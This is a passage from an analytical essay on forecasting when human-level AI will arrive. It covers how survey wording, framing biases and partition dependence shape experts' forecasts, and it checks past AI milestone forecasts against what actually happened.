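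A defender could answer that a forecast date should stay the same as long as progress goes as expected. Between 2016 and 2022 the expected wait fell from 45 years to 37, so the researchers were in effect reporting that AI was on schedule. Acceleration would not have been a reason to change the date if they had already allowed for it. On this view, ChatGPT was a real surprise because, unlike its predecessors, it came ahead of schedule. The defence would be more convincing if the forecasts for single tasks had also been on schedule, but most of those had moved later since 2016.

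The least flattering explanation is that publicity moved the forecasts. Grace and colleagues point out that the year brought two widely signed open letters on AI safety and the first serious moves towards regulation. Carlsmith reports a suggestion from Grace that people may be able to keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, and that the number they give depends on which part, which might explain how publicity could affect their answers. These differences would ordinarily average out across a large sample, as one respondent thinks of a failed robot and another of a clever program, but not when everyone has just been using the same chatbot.

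However, the average chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell. Unfinished questionnaires may account for part of that fall, but there is no sign of the rise we would expect if researchers had simply echoed the headlines, since the open letters warned of danger. Forecasts for language tasks can't show whether researchers were responding to evidence or publicity, because both were about language. Some of the publicity was also evidence, since it is reasonable to take notice when respected colleagues say publicly that they have shortened their own forecasts.

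Most likely, researchers learned something real about language systems in 2023, and many of them also updated on several years of earlier progress that their previous answers had neglected. The survey data don't show how much of the 15 points came from each. A future survey could find out by asking each respondent for three dates: her current forecast, her forecast if a named milestone is reached within a year, and her forecast if it isn't. If the milestone is reached and her forecast moves much further than she said it would, something besides the milestone changed it.

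### The same shift on Metaculus

For comparison, Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who submits them, asks when someone will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in early 2025.

That is a fall from 16 years away to 6, a much larger proportional change than ESPAI's fall from 24 to 18 between late 2023 and late 2024. The dates aren't comparable, because the Metaculus question sets specific tests for a system to pass and doesn't require it to beat people at every task, but the direction of change is. Metaculus has no 2022 drop-outs, no new conferences and no randomly assigned formats, so its fall is a further reason to doubt that the ESPAI shift was an accident of survey method.

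*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that agreement among independent methods (surveys, forecasting sites and models based on computing power) strengthens the evidence that human-level AI is nearer than people used to think. The methods are less independent than that argument assumes. Survey respondents and Metaculus users read the same announcements, try the same products and see one another's forecasts. If they all overreacted to ChatGPT, their forecasts would agree just as closely.

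The Metaculus date has since reversed direction and moved later. In July 2026 the site's list of AGI questions showed October 2032, more than nine months later than the date it gave in early 2025. Because a year and a half had passed, the expected wait hardly changed and is still about six years. A forecast can move later without bad news. If a forecaster gives a milestone the same small chance every month, her median date slips by a month for every month the milestone fails to arrive, and the date holds still only if progress is faster than she expected. ESPAI's newest answers date from December 2024, before this reversal, so the survey can't yet show whether AI researchers have also stopped moving their dates earlier.

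## Why wording moves judgements, and how much it moves other experts

News about AI can explain why researchers' forecast dates changed between survey waves, but not why two groups in the same wave gave different answers to two versions of a question. Psychologists have studied such differences for decades, mostly with questions about weather, sport, illness and money. One of their two main explanations is based on how much a description brings to mind, and the other on how many options people think there are.

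### What a description brings to mind

In ordinary probability theory, a probability belongs to an event, so two descriptions of the same event must get the same number. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions instead. A description $A$ has some amount of support $s(A)$, roughly the strength of the reasons for it that a person can think of. The judged probability of $A$ rather than $B$ is its share of the total:

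$$P(A\text{ rather than }B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

The theory also assumes that a list of parts has at least as much support as a general phrase for the same event. Someone who reads "natural causes of death" won't think of every disease, so "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" brings more causes to mind. Listing an event's parts, which psychologists call unpacking, should therefore raise its judged probability, and unpacking the alternative should lower it.

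Asking a more detailed question can make people's estimates more accurate or less accurate. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%, closer to the true figure of 92%. Dividing unnatural causes in the same way raised the total from 32% to 53%, further from the true figure of 8%.

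The effect also appears in how much people would pay for insurance. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) cites a 1993 experiment in which many people would pay more for insurance covering hospital stays for "any disease or accident" than for "any reason", which includes diseases and accidents.

Support theory may explain why FAOL dates are so late, although this is an inference from experiments on other subjects. The questions before FAOL in effect unpacked the alternative, "some job is still left", into particular jobs. Named jobs have more support than the vague thought that some job might remain, so the judged chance of full automation by any given year should fall.

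The theory fits the control question less well. It explains how the parts of a catastrophe can together seem more likely than the whole, but in ESPAI a single part, loss of control, got slightly higher answers than the whole. For the theory to explain this, naming loss of control would have to bring more reasons to mind than the broad phrase "future AI advances" does. That is possible, but the basic theory doesn't predict it.

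### The pull towards an even split

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, looked at the number of options rather than the detail of their descriptions. Their best-known example is about next week's weather. The question of whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day seems to have two answers, yes and no. When the question is whether the hottest day will be Sunday, people may think of seven candidates. Someone who knows nothing about the forecast and treats the options as equally likely will answer 1/2 to the first question and 1/7 to the second, although both are about the same event.

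Psychologists call this equal division an ignorance prior. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start from it and then adjust too little for what they know, so their answers depend on how the possibilities are divided. This effect is called partition dependence.

Fox and Rottenstreich, later joined by Kelly See, expressed the compromise as a formula. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the number of options that count for and against the event, and let $e$ be the odds that a person's evidence supports. The stated odds are then

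$$\text{stated odds}=\left(\frac{n_A}{n_B}\right)^{1-\lambda}\times e^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is how far the person relies on the evidence. At $\lambda=1$ the number of options makes no difference. At $\lambda=0$ nothing else does.

Suppose someone's evidence supports odds of 1 to 9 (a 10% probability) and $\lambda$ is 0.5, so both parts of the formula become square roots. With two options (1 to 1), the first part is 1 and the second is the square root of 1/9, or 1/3, which gives odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. With five options, one for the event and four against, the first part is the square root of 1/4, which halves the odds to 1 to 6, or 14%.

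| Reliance on evidence, $\lambda$ | Answer with two options | Answer with five options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 12% | 11% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If the formula is right and $\lambda$ reflects how much people know, sensitivity to wording is a sign of weak evidence. Changing the options moves the judgement of the person with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 by eleven points, and that of the person with 0.9 by about one.

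Suleymanov derives a similar rule from a different idea of what people are doing. In his model, a person has an underlying belief and wants to report something close to it, but also prefers to stay noncommittal, which pulls the report towards an even split. If the underlying belief gives option $i$ probability $\pi_i$, the report is

$$\frac{\pi_i^{\lambda}}{\sum_j \pi_j^{\lambda}}$$

This reduces to the formula above when the other options are equally likely. Otherwise, the number of options matters a little less. If the four other options have probabilities of 60%, 20%, 5% and 5%, the person in the example says 16% instead of 14%.

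The two rules look almost the same, but a low $\lambda$ means something different in each. In Suleymanov's model, the person may have a definite belief but decline to commit to it in the answer. Caution about putting a number on a form would then produce the same sensitivity to wording as a lack of information.

A rival formula, from Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008), is a plain weighted average of the belief and the even split. The two formulas give fairly similar answers for a belief of 10%, but very different ones for very small probabilities. If someone believes the chance of a disaster is one in a million and gives the even split a weight of a tenth, the weighted average is 5% with two options and 2% with five, while the power formula gives about four in a million with two options. Whether a stated 5% chance of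 catastrophe could come from someone who hardly believes in it therefore depends heavily on which formula is closer to the truth.

### Whether learning weakens the pull

*Between Ignorance and Truth* (See, Fox and Rottenstreich, 2006) tested the role of knowledge. Participants watched sequences of coloured shapes in which some colours and shapes came up more often than others, then judged how likely each was. Their answers fell between the frequencies they had seen and an even split. The pull towards the even split was weaker among people who were more confident about what they had learned. This is the most direct experimental support for linking framing effects to thin evidence. But when the experimenters made the options especially prominent, confident people were affected just as much as everyone else. Confidence is also, at best, an indirect measure of how much evidence someone has.

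*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (2023) offers a reason why the pull should fade. On this account, people estimate a probability by calling cases to mind and counting how often the event occurs, and they begin as if they had already seen each option a few times. If a person calls up $N$ cases, $k$ of them with the event, and the starting point is worth one case for each of $M$ options, a standard Bayesian estimate is

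$$\frac{k+1}{N+M}$$

With one hit in ten cases, the estimate is 17% for two options and 13% for five. With ten hits in a hundred cases, it is 10.8% and 10.5%, so the number of options hardly matters once there are enough cases. However, these are only the cases that the person recalls while answering. An expert who knows a great deal but spends ten seconds on a question might recall only a few, and her answer would then depend on the wording about as much as a beginner's.

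Most comparisons, including Fox and Clemen's, find that the bias shrinks as people know more about the subject. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found weaker partition dependence among people with more experience telling the options apart, and among people with stronger preferences. That study was about dividing money and choosing things to consume, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't show that it holds for probabilities.

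The original experiments on probabilities were small. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated studies that had between 42 and 94 people each. For the repeat, they recruited 603 Americans online and randomly gave each person wording that suggested either a yes-or-no split or the full set of options. The table shows the average answers, the effect size $d$ (the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of answers) and the $\lambda$ that the power formula implies for those averages.

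| Event | Yes-or-no wording | Full-set wording | Size of $d$ | Implied $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest of 7 days | 32% | 27% | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Michigan wins a scoring title among 7 lacrosse teams | 28% | 25% | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| IBM's share price rises most of 30 companies | 20% | 18% | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| The warmest day is one of 5 weekdays out of 7 | 57% | 67% | 0.48 | 0.53 |
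| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs among 100 applicants | 60% | 48% | 0.40 | 0.77 |

All five differences go in the predicted direction, including the one for the weekday question, where the full set of options should raise the answer. The IBM difference could easily be due to chance, and the lacrosse difference passed one statistical test and failed another. Ding and Feldman also asked participants to choose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if IBM's shares rose most. In the original experiment, 23% took the bet with yes-or-no wording and 11% with the other wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, so the effect did not reappear, though nobody stood to win real money. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, but FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records it as mixed.

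The implied values of $\lambda$ are not in the order we would expect if $\lambda$ measured how much people know. The value is highest for the IBM question, where almost nobody had any relevant knowledge, and much lower for the job applicant, about whom everyone had read part of a recommendation letter. The likely reason is that the wording did not change how people counted the options for IBM. In both groups, about 41% of people gave an answer of 8% or less, close to one in thirty, so many people with the yes-or-no wording had apparently counted the thirty companies as the options without being prompted. A framing effect can therefore be small even when people know very little, if they divide up the possibilities in the same way under both wordings.

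People's answers can also be unstable when they have all the information they need. Suleymanov fitted his model to a 2017 experiment in which people judged the results of tossing a coin, where the rules of probability settle every answer. Their answers still depended on how the experimenters grouped the results. They had trouble working out what the information implied, as forecasters often do.

He also found that a single $\lambda$ didn't fit all the groupings. For some, the correct probabilities predicted people's answers better than the model did, and the model fit well only when $\lambda$ could vary between groupings. He suggests that a person might be sure a share index will end the year below 7,000 but much less sure how to divide that chance between the range from 6,500 to 7,000 and anything lower. If so, a low $\lambda$ on one question is no reason to expect a low $\lambda$ on the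 next.

The effect also persists when people have money at stake and plenty of data. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (2013) found partition dependence in a laboratory market and in a experiment lasting several weeks with bets on basketball and World Cup football. Prices in existing markets for economic statistics and horse racing were consistent with it. The racing data covered 6.3 million starts, and Caltech reports that bettors rated long shots' chances higher when fewer horses ran. Long shots do have a better chance in a small field, so this is a bias only to the extent that bettors exaggerated the difference, which the researchers concluded they did.

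### Five outcomes and two

The formula can also be applied to ESPAI's catastrophe questions, though this is an inference because the survey team did not design them to test partition dependence. With two options for the general question and five for the five-outcome question, the 2023 averages of 16.2% and 9% imply a $\lambda$ of about 0.5 and an underlying probability of about 4%.

This is probably too simple. The median was 5% on both questions, and the same formula applied to the medians gives a $\lambda$ of 1, which means no partition dependence. The formula also describes one person's answer, while a group's mean may average over very different kinds of people.

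For example, suppose that 24% of respondents split the options evenly, answering 50% on the general question and 20% on the other, and that everyone else averaged 5.5% on both. The two means would match the observed ones exactly, but about a quarter of answers to the general question would be 50%. In the 2024 wave, only 26% of respondents to the direct questions gave a chance of at least 25%, so nearly everyone with a high estimate would have to be guessing. Even splitting also fails to explain why more people answered at least 10% on the general question, because both 20% and 50% exceed 10%. Partition dependence may well account for part of the gap, but some respondents must also have had different events in mind.

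Two changes to the survey would settle much of this. First, a random half of respondents could give the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome against "anything else", while the other half divided 100% among the usual five outcomes, so that both groups judged the same event. Second, separate groups could each judge one of the five outcomes on its own. If people are pulled towards 50% each time, the five averages will add up to more than 100%, and the size of the excess will help show how strong the pull is. For example, with three equally likely outcomes and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, people would give each outcome 41%, for a total of 124%.

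### No settled opinion, or a vague question

Political scientists have argued about unstable survey answers since 1964, when Philip Converse published *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. He used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people gave answers in one year that poorly predicted their answers in another. More surprisingly, the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 answers.

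If people had changed their minds gradually, the correlation between their answers would have fallen as the gap between surveys grew. For example, a correlation of 0.6 after two years (1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 none) would fall to 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, after four years if opinions kept drifting at the same rate. Converse concluded that a minority had real opinions, which hardly changed, while most people had none and answered almost at random. If 40% of a sample never change their answers and the rest answer at random, the correlation is 0.4 however long the gap.

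Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions would produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion but turns it into an answer slightly differently each time because the question is imprecise. If real differences between people account for 40% of the variation in answers and this error accounts for the rest, the correlation is again 0.4 for every gap. After correcting for the error, Achen found that the underlying opinions were very stable. He also found that the error was nearly as large for educated and politically interested people as for others, which is hard to reconcile with Converse's picture of an informed minority and an indifferent majority.

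However, Achen's correction counts all short-lived variation as measurement error, even when it comes from people who have no opinion and pick an answer at random. The statistics can show that a group's answers have a stable component, but not whether the instability comes from the questions or the people.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that most people have relevant and often conflicting considerations, and answer from whichever ones are on their minds. Such people have something to base an answer on but have never combined it into a single opinion. A different question, or the same question on another day, brings different considerations to mind.

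None of these writers was trying to explain differences between randomly assigned groups. People who answer as if by coin toss would give the same average answer to every version of a question. Converse's view can explain framing effects only if people without opinions take cues from the question, for instance by dividing 100% evenly among the options it lists. Achen's view can explain them if people understand the versions differently, as they might with "task" and "occupation". It less easily explains the gap between answer formats, because both groups read the same definition of HLMI.

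### Physicians and other professionals

Training and experience reduce partition dependence but don't remove it. Suleymanov lists studies that found it among lawyers, car mechanics, restaurant managers, physicians and options traders. When the options traders knew the probabilities, their choices followed the standard theory of rational choice, but when they had to judge the probabilities themselves, their answers depended on how the experimenters had divided up the possibilities. Ding and Feldman mention a study in which experienced human resources staff picked job applicants who varied more on whichever attribute the list was grouped by, such as gender or university. Fox and Clemen found the bias even in leading decision analysts, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from other people.

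An experiment with physicians comes closest to a forecaster's situation. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors the same description of a woman with abdominal pain. One group gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and put the last at 50% on average. The other group was given three additional diagnoses. Their probabilities for those three and "none of the above" added up to 69%, though these covered the same possibilities that the first group had put at 50%. Unpacking "none of the above" moved the answer by 19 points, even though the doctors had long training and identical facts.

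The most famous framing experiment on physicians involved choices rather than probabilities. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked radiologists, business students and patients to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some participants read how many people survive:

| Out of 100 patients, number still alive | Surgery | Radiation |
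|---|---|---|
| Just after treatment | 90 | 100 |
| After one year | 68 | 77 |
| After five years | 34 | 22 |

Other participants read how many die, so the first figure they saw for surgery was 10 deaths instead of 90 survivors. Among the physicians, 84% chose surgery after reading about survival and 50% after reading about deaths. The effect was at least as large for physicians as for patients.

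Thin evidence about the treatments can't explain that 34-point difference, because every participant had the full figures and could convert one version into the other by subtracting from 100. The physicians may have lacked a settled view on how much immediate risk is worth taking for a better chance of living five years. This result is a counterexample to the claim that only ill-informed people respond to framing, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasts, since no one in the experiment had to estimate anything.

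The mechanisms may also be different. The usual explanation for results like this is prospect theory, in which people take more risks to avoid losses than to secure gains. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) points out that prospect theory can't explain why people react differently to ground beef described by its percentage of lean meat or of fat, because neither description involves a risky option. It adds that researchers now have many competing models. Neither result has much to do with counting options.

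*Doctors and Patients' Susceptibility to Framing Bias* (2011), a later randomised trial by Perneger and Agoritsas, also found that wording affects doctors' judgements. Swiss doctors and former hospital patients read different descriptions of a hypothetical new drug. Both groups thought better of the drug when they read the relative reduction in deaths than when they read the absolute survival rates, and the bias was about as strong in the doctors as in the patients.

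### Philosophers and climate negotiators

Philosophers are an interesting test because noticing when two descriptions are equivalent is part of their job. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave philosophers and other academics a set of moral dilemmas, including a version of a problem by Tversky and Kahneman. In that problem, a disease will kill 600 people unless officials choose between a safe programme and a risky one. In the first wording, the safe programme saves 200 people and the risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. In the second, the safe programme means that 400 people will die. In Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment, 72% of participants chose the safe programme in the first wording and 22% in the second.

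The philosophers showed substantial framing effects, no smaller than those of the other academics. Making them wait and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case didn't reduce the effects. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who said they were familiar with this kind of framing effect, had expertise on the issue, or had a stable opinion before the experiment. Asking people whether they have already made up their minds may therefore be a poor way to find reliable respondents.

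The disease problem has replicated well, although *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein and colleagues, 2014), which repeated it with 36 samples, found an effect only a little over half the original size. Researchers disagree more about what it shows. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, so they are not choosing between equivalent descriptions. The effect disappeared in his experiments when he wrote "exactly 200", but Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) found that it survived such clarifications. Like Converse and Achen, they disagree about whether people respond inconsistently to one question or consistently to two.

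Climate change would be a useful comparison for AI because its forecasts also span many decades but rest on long records and tested physical models. The closest experiment is *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017). At the 2015 Paris conference, negotiators and other policymakers estimated global warming by 2100 and then saw a summary of climate models' forecasts in one of three randomly assigned formats. They gave the models less weight than their own earlier beliefs, but gave them more weight if they saw each model's estimate as well as the overall range. MBA students started with similar beliefs and moved closer to the models, but the format made no difference to their responses.

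In that experiment, presentation affected the professionals more than the students, which suggests that experience doesn't always protect people from such effects. But the experiment varied how people received information, whereas ESPAI varies how they report a forecast, and climate negotiators aren't necessarily climate scientists. A closer comparison would be to ask climate scientists when average warming will pass 2°C, using the fixed-probabilities format for a random half and the fixed-years format for the rest. The gap between the two groups could then be compared with the 17-year gap between the two formats for HLMI.

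## Whether the forecasts have been accurate, and whether consistency predicts accuracy

Accuracy is a separate check on what researchers know. If their forecasts kept coming true, it would matter less that their answers change with the wording, but even stable answers would be worth little if the forecasts kept failing. Nobody can score the HLMI and FAOL dates yet, because both are still in the future. But psychologists have studied whether people who give consistent probabilities tend to be right, and AI systems have already reached some of the nearer milestones in the same surveys.

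### Coherence as a clue to accuracy

A fully accurate set of probabilities gives 100% to each true statement and 0% to each false one, so it is always coherent, meaning that it follows the rules of probability. But coherent probabilities can still be wrong. Someone certain that Buzz Aldrin was the first man on the moon can coherently give Aldrin 100%, Neil Armstrong 0%, and "one of the two" 100%.

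The example comes from an experiment in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), in which 58 psychology students judged related statements on 60 topics. Suppose a student gives Armstrong 70%, Aldrin 40% and "one of the two" 80%. The first two numbers should add up to the third, and they exceed it by 30 points. The nearest coherent set is 60%, 30% and 90%. If $p_i$ are the stated probabilities and $y_i$ the nearest coherent ones, the student's incoherence is the distance between them:

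$$\iota=\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2}=\sqrt{0.1^2+0.1^2+0.1^2}\approx 0.17$$

Switching to the coherent set lowers the student's total squared error by 0.03 whoever was first on the moon, from 0.29 to 0.26 if it was Armstrong and from 0.89 to 0.86 if it was Aldrin. Repairing the incoherence always reduces the error, but most of it remains because the student doesn't know enough about the moon landing.

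Incoherence might still help to identify people who know less. Early studies found no consistent correlation between coherence and accuracy. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) argues that those studies were too small to find one, and that their coherence measure let opposite violations cancel out while their accuracy measure did not. Later studies, including one on baseball predictions, did find correlations, and superforecasters are more coherent than other forecasters.

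Collins and colleagues tested the link by giving coherent people more weight in the group average. One of their rules gives each person a weight of $e^{-\beta\iota}$, so a larger $\beta$ reduces the weight of incoherent people more. With $\beta=10$, the student above counts for about 18% as much as a perfectly coherent one. When they reanalysed the students' answers, weighting cut the average error by up to 21.4% compared with a plain average. That is the best result from many combinations of rule and group size, so the typical gain was smaller.

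Weighting people's answers by their consistency worked better when related statements were far apart in the questionnaire. People who see the statements together can make their numbers add up without knowing the answer. When dozens of other questions separate the statements, people who stay consistent are more likely to know the answer.

The second dataset came from 2,858 people who read about an island with two species of turtle. They received some of the probabilities linking species to genes and had to work out the others, which is possible with Bayes' theorem. Weighting cut the error by up to 38.0%, but the task tested only coherent reasoning. Four participants answered 50% to every question. Their answers were coherent but very inaccurate, and the most extreme weighting sometimes gave them a great deal of influence.

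The benefit also depended on measuring coherence on the same question. When Collins and colleagues weighted the students by their coherence on the other 59 topics, accuracy improved much less, and hardly at all when related statements had appeared together. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* used nearly half a million real forecasts about the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people, and weighting them by credibility also improved accuracy.

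These results carry over poorly to forecasts of HLMI. Participants in the turtle study had all the numbers they needed, and some of the students already knew the answers. AI researchers can't calculate the date of HLMI from known figures or recall it from memory, so coherent answers from them may be a sign of more careful reasoning, but not of knowing the date.

ESPAI's analysts already use a crude form of coherence weighting by excluding answers whose probabilities fall over time. The published answers could also be used to test whether respondents who were consistent across the whole survey gave more accurate dates for tasks that AI systems have since mastered.

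### Eight milestones

Grace and colleagues call a task feasible when a lab with top resources could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try. For scoring forecasts, a convincing demonstration proves that a task was feasible by that date, and perhaps earlier, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the task was infeasible, because the labs may not have tried.

The table below covers eight milestones whose outcome is known or can be narrowed down. The 2016 dates come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018). The paper on the later waves shows dates for individual tasks only as points on charts, so the 2023 column gives limits that follow from its text and the order of the tasks in the charts. The middle column shows how the average number of years until a 50% chance of each milestone changed between 2022 and 2023, among respondents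 who named years. None of these changes was statistically significant, so the 2022 forecasts were probably close to those of 2023.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | Change in wait, 2022 to 2023 | 2023 forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 1.0 year shorter | By 2028 | Probably feasible by 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as quicksort, from a specification and examples | 2024 | 2.5 years shorter | By 2028 | Feasible by 2022 |
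| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | 1.2 years shorter | By 2028 | Probably feasible by 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time, given video of the screen | 2022 | 0.5 years longer | By 2028 | No demonstration by 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | 2022 | 0.7 years shorter | By 2033 | Almost certainly not feasible by 2022 |
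| Find and fix a security flaw in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use | Not asked | Not asked in 2022 | By 2033 | Feasible by 2025 |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2.9 years shorter | By 2033 | Very probably feasible by 2026 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2059 | 0.1 years longer | Between 2033 and 2047 | Unverified claims in 2026 |

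The poker program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2019. A program could probably win a tournament too, though tournaments have larger tables and changing stakes. From late 2022, anyone with access to ChatGPT could test it on the Python task. In a study by Herbold and colleagues (2023), teachers rated ChatGPT's essays higher than those of secondary-school students, though the essays were argumentative rather than historical.

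In 2019 the StarCraft program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, but it received lists of units instead of video and had not shown that it could beat the very best players. The fastest laundry-folding robot in the 2022 research literature needed almost two minutes per garment, far longer than a shop assistant takes. Robot makers have since published impressive videos, but a maker's own video doesn't establish that its robot matches the median employee.

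The evidence on security flaws is better because an independent body ran the test. In the final of a 2025 competition held by DARPA, the US defence research agency, autonomous systems found and patched previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software. Respondents in 2023 had given 33 tasks even odds of being done by AI within ten years, and they expected this one to come last.

The evidence for the Putnam competition is indirect. In 2025, International Mathematical Olympiad coordinators gave a Google DeepMind system a gold-medal score, and AI systems have since solved much harder problems. A leading lab could very likely now match the best undergraduates within a year of trying.

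The last row shows why a developer's announcement isn't enough. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it has not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the company says that results without a formal, computer-checkable proof could contain errors. If top journals regularly accept such papers, and the model also chose the theorems, the 2016 forecast will have been more than thirty years too late.

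The forecasts are even-odds dates, so if they are good, about half of the milestones should arrive early and half late. An early arrival therefore doesn't by itself make a forecast bad. Of the five tasks whose dates, as forecast in 2016, have passed, three were feasible in time and two apparently were not, which is as close to an even split as five tasks allow. But the five were chosen because their outcomes are fairly clear, so they aren't a random sample, and the Putnam forecast missed by about a quarter of a century.

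### Whether researchers were right to push dates back

Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and for 15 of them the predicted date had moved later. For some tasks it had to, because every fitted curve starts from zero on the day of the survey, which puts the median date in the future even if machines have already mastered the task. The team kept all the old tasks in the survey, whether or not it thought AI had achieved them. For example, the 2016 survey's date for poker was 2020, so any forecast made in 2022 or 2023 had to be later.

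Researchers were right to push back their dates for laundry and StarCraft, since the dates forecast in 2016 had passed without AI achieving either. They had no good reason to push back their dates for writing and simple programming. In October 2023, respondents still predicted future dates for the history essay and the Python code, although millions of people were already using chatbots for both.

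The three tasks whose forecast dates moved earlier appear to be writing a bestseller, winning the Putnam competition and proving publishable theorems, which had some of the most distant dates in 2016. The revision was in the right direction for at least the Putnam competition. The average one-year shift towards earlier dates in 2023 also seems to have been in the right direction for writing and programming, but too small.

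The errors thus depend on the kind of task. Researchers in 2016 predicted dates that were too early for robots and too late for machines mastering writing and mathematics. This judgement partly relies on hindsight, and we can't tell from eight milestones whether the pattern holds for the other tasks.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's record

The Forecasting Research Institute asks its LEAP panel questions that are easier to score, because most name a measurement and a deadline. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports the first three rounds. The 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and explained their forecasts in writing, which is much more effort than ESPAI requires.

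Few of the panel's questions have been settled so far. One that effectively has concerns FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on its first three tiers by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only about 23% of the experts had a median forecast of 90% or more. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the fourth and hardest tier. A system that can do this would almost certainly score above 75% on the easier tiers, more than three years before the date in the question. (Epoch AI had by then corrected errors in 42% of all the problems, so the test had changed somewhat.)

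In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute itself concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

However, the order in which results like these arrive is misleading, because a forecast for 2030 can already prove too slow in 2026 but can't be shown to be too fast until 2030. The panel's other median forecasts for 2030 include AI assisting with 18% of US work hours and using 7% of US electricity. Those forecasts could still prove too high if adoption disappoints.

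Questions with early, fixed deadlines avoid this problem. The institute included some in its 2022 tournament and scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result by mid-2025 | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21% | 9% |
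| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 44% | 20% |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 9% | 2% |

In all four rows, both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters underestimated it by more. The results are not independent, because the same advance in language models was behind all four. A single surprise could have produced them all, so they are weak evidence of a permanent bias.

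The newest test of the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts will come at the end of 2026. It uses a measure from METR, a research organisation, of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a starting point of 1.5 hours in April 2026 and median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) puts the recent doubling time for this measure at 4.2 months, which would give about 6 hours by the end of the year if it held.

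The same panel gave even odds that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. If the pace in the experts' forecast for 2026 continued, AI would reach that point in autumn 2027. The two forecasts are consistent if the experts expect progress to slow, but the 2030 date depends on that slowdown and the 2026 forecast doesn't include it. For the same milestone, superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

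That result reverses the usual order. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters generally expect slightly less progress than experts, and that the public expects even less on most questions. Experts were closer to the truth than the public on FrontierMath, and closer than superforecasters on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament. General forecasting skill doesn't settle who is right about AI. Members of the public who had forecast well in other studies did not systematically expect more or less AI progress than those who had forecast poorly.

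### Errors that a larger survey can't remove

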